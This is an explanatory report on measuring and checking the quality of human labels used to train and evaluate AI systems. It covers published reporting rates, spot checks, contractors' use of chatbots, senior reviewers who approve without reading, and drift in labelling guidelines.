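Individual labels are the most useful of these, because a user can recalculate agreement from them and find the disputed items. A user can also check whether the data depends too much on who produced it. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis by Geva, Goldberg and Berant of widely used language-understanding datasets, in which a model could predict which annotator had produced an example. A model trained on such data may learn the annotators' habits along with the task.

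Time records need more careful interpretation, because a reviewer can seem thorough after leaving a page open over lunch, or idle while looking up a dose in another window. The share of reviews finished very quickly is usually more informative than the average time.

Labels may still be good even if some records are missing. To check, the user can have new people relabel a random sample that includes undisputed items. Other tests, such as giving a reviewer the same item twice without telling them, work only while labelling is under way. But large datasets often contain accidental duplicates, and if one reviewer labelled both copies, the two labels show how consistent that reviewer was.

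### What published papers report

*Who Annotates in NLP?*, published in June 2026, measured how often language-processing papers give details of this kind. The researchers searched titles and abstracts from major publication venues for terms such as "human evaluation", and ended up with 1,603 papers from 2018 to 2025 that described 2,667 labelling tasks. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in 26 fields per task. To test the model, the researchers filled in the same fields by hand for 72 other tasks. At least two people read each paper and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. The model matched the settled answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people working separately had matched each other (79.2%).

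| What the paper reported | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one agreement statistic | 34% | 42% |
| Guidelines complete enough to repeat the work | 20% | 40% |
| Training for the annotators | 13% | 21% |
| Quality control or filtering after labelling | 28% | 24% |
| Any method of settling disagreements | 23% | 24% |
| Adjudication by an expert | 1.8% | 2.2% |

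Some of the gaps are harmless. Agreement and adjudication don't apply when one person labels each item, and a paper may leave out a step the team took. Still, a reader of a typical paper can't tell how the team handled disagreement. Over the whole period, 336 tasks used a majority vote, 128 used discussion, and only 56 (2.1%) used expert adjudication.

The 2.1% is a rough figure because the model matched the hand-checked answer on how a team settled disagreements for about 80% of tasks, and errors in the other 20% could easily halve or double so small a category. People also struggled with some fields. Agreement (alpha) between two people judging whether a paper reported quality control after labelling was only 0.19, which the researchers attribute partly to vague descriptions in the papers.

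The keyword search may also have favoured papers by researchers who take human labelling seriously, so reporting in other papers could be worse. None of the 26 fields covers time per item, reasons for escalation, guideline versions or the release of individual labels, so the survey can't show how often researchers publish those.

Papers that used people to evaluate a model reported less about their annotation than papers that built a dataset. In 2022, the field's main conferences introduced a checklist of questions for authors about annotation and ethics. Reporting had been improving since 2018, but it improved more slowly after that. The survey can't establish why, but reporting still has gaps despite the checklist.

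The survey's example of good reporting is a 2023 project by Haber and colleagues, in which 14 people labelled 15,000 online comments, with three annotators per comment. All three agreed on whether the comment was an attack in 49.4% of cases. Experts settled the language label for the 3.9% of comments where all three had chosen differently. From these figures, a reader can work out that experts decided about 585 language labels and that annotators split two to one on about half of the attack labels.

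### What annotation teams do

Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, nine of them as managers. Eight of the ten checked quality by looking through some of the labels to see whether they passed the "sniff test". Seven calculated agreement, and four compared labels with reference labels. The interviewees neither documented nor published their informal spot checks. Ten researchers in North America can't represent the whole industry, though earlier work also found the practice widespread.

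A spot check can catch a gross failure, such as a column of labels that has slipped by one row, but it is poor at finding scattered errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, someone who checks 20 at random will find no errors 36% of the time. A checker who reads the label before judging the item may also accept a wrong label because it seems plausible. When a supplier says that staff reviewed the data, the user should ask how many labels they checked, how they chose them, whether they judged each item before seeing its label, and how many labels were wrong.

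Teams seldom check whether a reviewer would give the same label again. Abercrombie and colleagues, whom Harvey and colleagues cite, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported such a check. One interviewee seemed surprised by the idea, and another called it "low-hanging fruit".

When labels look wrong, Harvey and colleagues recommend finding the source of the error before choosing a remedy. Most of the sources they list resemble the causes that senior reviewers can record for disputes, such as slips and unclear rules. They also list the annotator's identity. A label from the wrong kind of annotator, such as a language model in a survey of human preferences, is unusable however sensible it looks.

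Managers often assume that the annotator made a mistake. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that some managers blamed all low agreement on workers and refused to pay large numbers of them.

### Experts with too little time

A supplier can truthfully say that experts labelled the data even if those experts had no time to use their expertise. In October 2026, the news site Bianet interviewed "Victoria", a communications specialist who evaluated AI output for a leading AI laboratory through a contracting firm. She said that the client dramatically cut the time allowed for each task, that workers weren't paid for tasks that ran over, and that team leaders rarely answered questions about changing rubrics. This is one anonymous worker's account, and it doesn't include the new time limit or any measure of the effect on quality. But it resembles the account of a shrinking timer that Casilli reproduces.

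If pay stops at the time limit, recorded times will probably bunch just below it. That suggests the limit is affecting the work, though people also tend to fill whatever time they have. A better test is to randomly assign items to the old or new limit, give both sets to the same experts, and plant known errors in each. The experts shouldn't know which items contain the planted errors, and the project has to pay for the full time under both limits. Suppose the experts catch 60 of 100 errors with 15 minutes per item and 40 of 100 with eight. The difference is 20 percentage points, give or take about 14, so the shorter limit is very likely causing them to miss errors.

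### Reviewers who use AI

Mercor, which supplies expert contractors to AI developers, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In a Wall Street Journal report republished by Mint in January 2026, a Mercor spokeswoman said that some contractors had been caught using AI to critique AI. Mercor requires contractors to install time-tracking software, partly to prevent this. The admission is more reliable than a rumour because it comes from the company, but the report gives no rate.

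Some studies have measured how often crowd workers use language models to write text. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected free-text answers from crowds. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-generated responses at least once, which is weak evidence of how many workers submit them. The paper also cites an estimate by Veselovsky and colleagues that 30–40% of workers relied on language models to produce text, and a study by Zhang and colleagues in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. Neither of these worker figures applies directly to experts or to people who only choose between labels.

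Of the 44 researchers, 28 had noticed an AI-like writing style and 28 had noticed unusually fast work. Neither sign proves AI use, because a careful prompt can disguise the style and a person may answer quickly out of laziness. Six of the 44 had left the suspect responses in their data without special treatment, so a user should ask the supplier what it did with such cases.

A reviewer who only clicks "safe" or "unsafe" leaves no writing style to examine, but the pattern of their labels can still suggest that they copied a language model. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) proposes looking at what a worker's labels have in common with other workers' labels after accounting for a model's labels. Suppose a model labels 200 chatbot answers safe, and other reviewers flag 20 of them. A reviewer who reads the answers should flag those 20 more often than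 the other 180. One who copies the model will flag none of the 200, and one who changes a few labels at random to hide the copying will flag both groups at about the same rate. The test is less reliable if the reviewer uses a different model from the one the team checks against, or if the other reviewers are also copying.

A team can also mix in items that chatbots are known to get wrong. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, for example, GPT-5.2 labelled far more comments about border control as hostile than people did. A reviewer who repeatedly makes the mistakes typical of a model may be copying it, though people can make the same mistakes unaided. The team will need new items as models improve.

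AI use is sometimes acceptable. Liu and colleagues let their annotators check answers with AI tools, and the full protocol produced better labels for training. But in a two-layer pipeline, two reviewers who ask the same chatbot may agree only because it gave them the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the mistake won't reach a senior reviewer. The guideline should specify which uses are allowed, and reviewers should record when they use a tool.

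### Seniors who approve without reading

Harvey and colleagues cite research in which people working with a language model adopted its labels even when they would have chosen differently alone. Senior reviewers may do the same with first-pass labels. Neither the interviews nor *Who Annotates in NLP?* reports how often seniors approve without reading, so a project has to measure its own rate.

The time log is the easiest place to start checking whether seniors read the items they adjudicate. Few people can read a 500-word answer in 15 seconds, let alone check it. A preference for whichever label appears first is another sign of skipped reading. If the software shows two conflicting labels in random order, a senior who reads the items should choose the top one about half the time. Chance alone would lead her to choose it in 130 of 200 disputes, or produce an equally uneven split, less than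 once in 10,000 times. If she always takes the top label when she hasn't read the item, that result means she skipped the reading in about 30% of disputes. This test won't detect other habits, such as always choosing "unsafe".

The team can also mix in known-answer items that display a wrong label as if the first-pass reviewers had agreed on it. A senior who is actually reading the items should correct most of the obvious errors. The team must remove the false labels afterwards, and it shouldn't judge her on items where competent people could disagree.

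A blind second adjudication tests the first reviewer's verdicts. Another senior reviewer gets the same evidence and guideline but doesn't see the first decision. Suppose the two reviewers agree on 85 of 100 disputes, each with two possible answers, only one of which is right. One reviewer must be wrong in each of the other 15, so their average error rate is at least 7.5% (15 errors in 200 verdicts), and any mistakes they share would raise it.

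Hidden repeats help explain the 15 disagreements. If the first senior judges the same 100 items again some weeks later and reverses herself on 14, ordinary inconsistency could account for most of the disagreements. If she reverses herself on only two, the seniors are probably interpreting the rule differently, and someone needs to choose one interpretation. The wait has to be long enough for her to forget the items, but Harvey and colleagues note that researchers haven't agreed on how long that is.

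### Reviewers who learn to predict the senior

Many projects score first-pass reviewers by how often they match the senior label. This rewards both good work and guessing what the senior will say. The pressure to score well can be strong. Victoria told Bianet that colleagues worried about losing their jobs over a single poorly rated task.

Under Coyne's extension model, this may be what the project wants. If the senior reviewer speaks for the company, a reviewer who can predict her reading of "urgent" is applying the company's rule. But it is a problem for questions of fact. If she wrongly believes that a double dose is harmless, reviewers who have learned to agree with her will stop flagging it, which removes the disputes that might have exposed her mistake.

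If disputes become rarer while accuracy on independently checked items stays the same, reviewers may be learning their senior's habits rather than better judgment. The team can test for this by comparing reviewers' labels with those of a senior from another group. Suppose that reviewers match their own senior on 75% of items and the outside senior on 74% at the start of a project, and that six months later the figures are 90% and 76%. The reviewers have mostly learned their own senior's habits, since their agreement with the outside senior has barely risen. If the two seniors disagree about company policy, the team should settle that first. For factual questions, it can take the known answers from reference works instead of from the senior who rates the reviewers.

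### Drift in the guideline

The meaning of a label can change during a project even if nobody edits the guideline. One person interviewed by Harvey and colleagues said that "your understanding of the construct will change" as you work through the data. Reviewers may also pick up rules that aren't in the guideline from chat messages, or invent their own when nobody answers their questions.

A rise in "unsafe" labels may mean that the reviewers' standard has drifted or that the chatbot's replies have become worse. To find out which, a team can set aside 100 replies at the start and slip them into the reviewers' queues again every few months. Suppose reviewers mark 40 of them "unsafe" in January and 55 in June. If 17 labels have changed from "safe" to "unsafe" and only two have changed the other way, the standard has almost certainly become stricter. Random inconsistency would produce roughly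 equal numbers of changes in each direction, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 times. The test works only if reviewers don't recognise the repeated replies, so the team should replace any that become memorable.

Version numbers help date the change. If the share of "unsafe" labels jumps when version 4 comes into use, the new wording probably caused it. If the share rises gradually under a single version, the reviewers have changed how they interpret the wording. In either case, the team has to decide which standard it wants and relabel the affected items, starting with those the changed rule covers.

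A sudden improvement in agreement also needs an explanation. Another interviewee worked on a project that labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The researchers struggled to agree whether to count an interrupted exchange once or three times, so they enlarged the unit of text and counted it once. This made agreement easier, but the data no longer recorded how often the jury had heard a stereotype repeated, and she thought repetition could affect its influence. Someone who saw only the higher agreement score would think the labels had improved.
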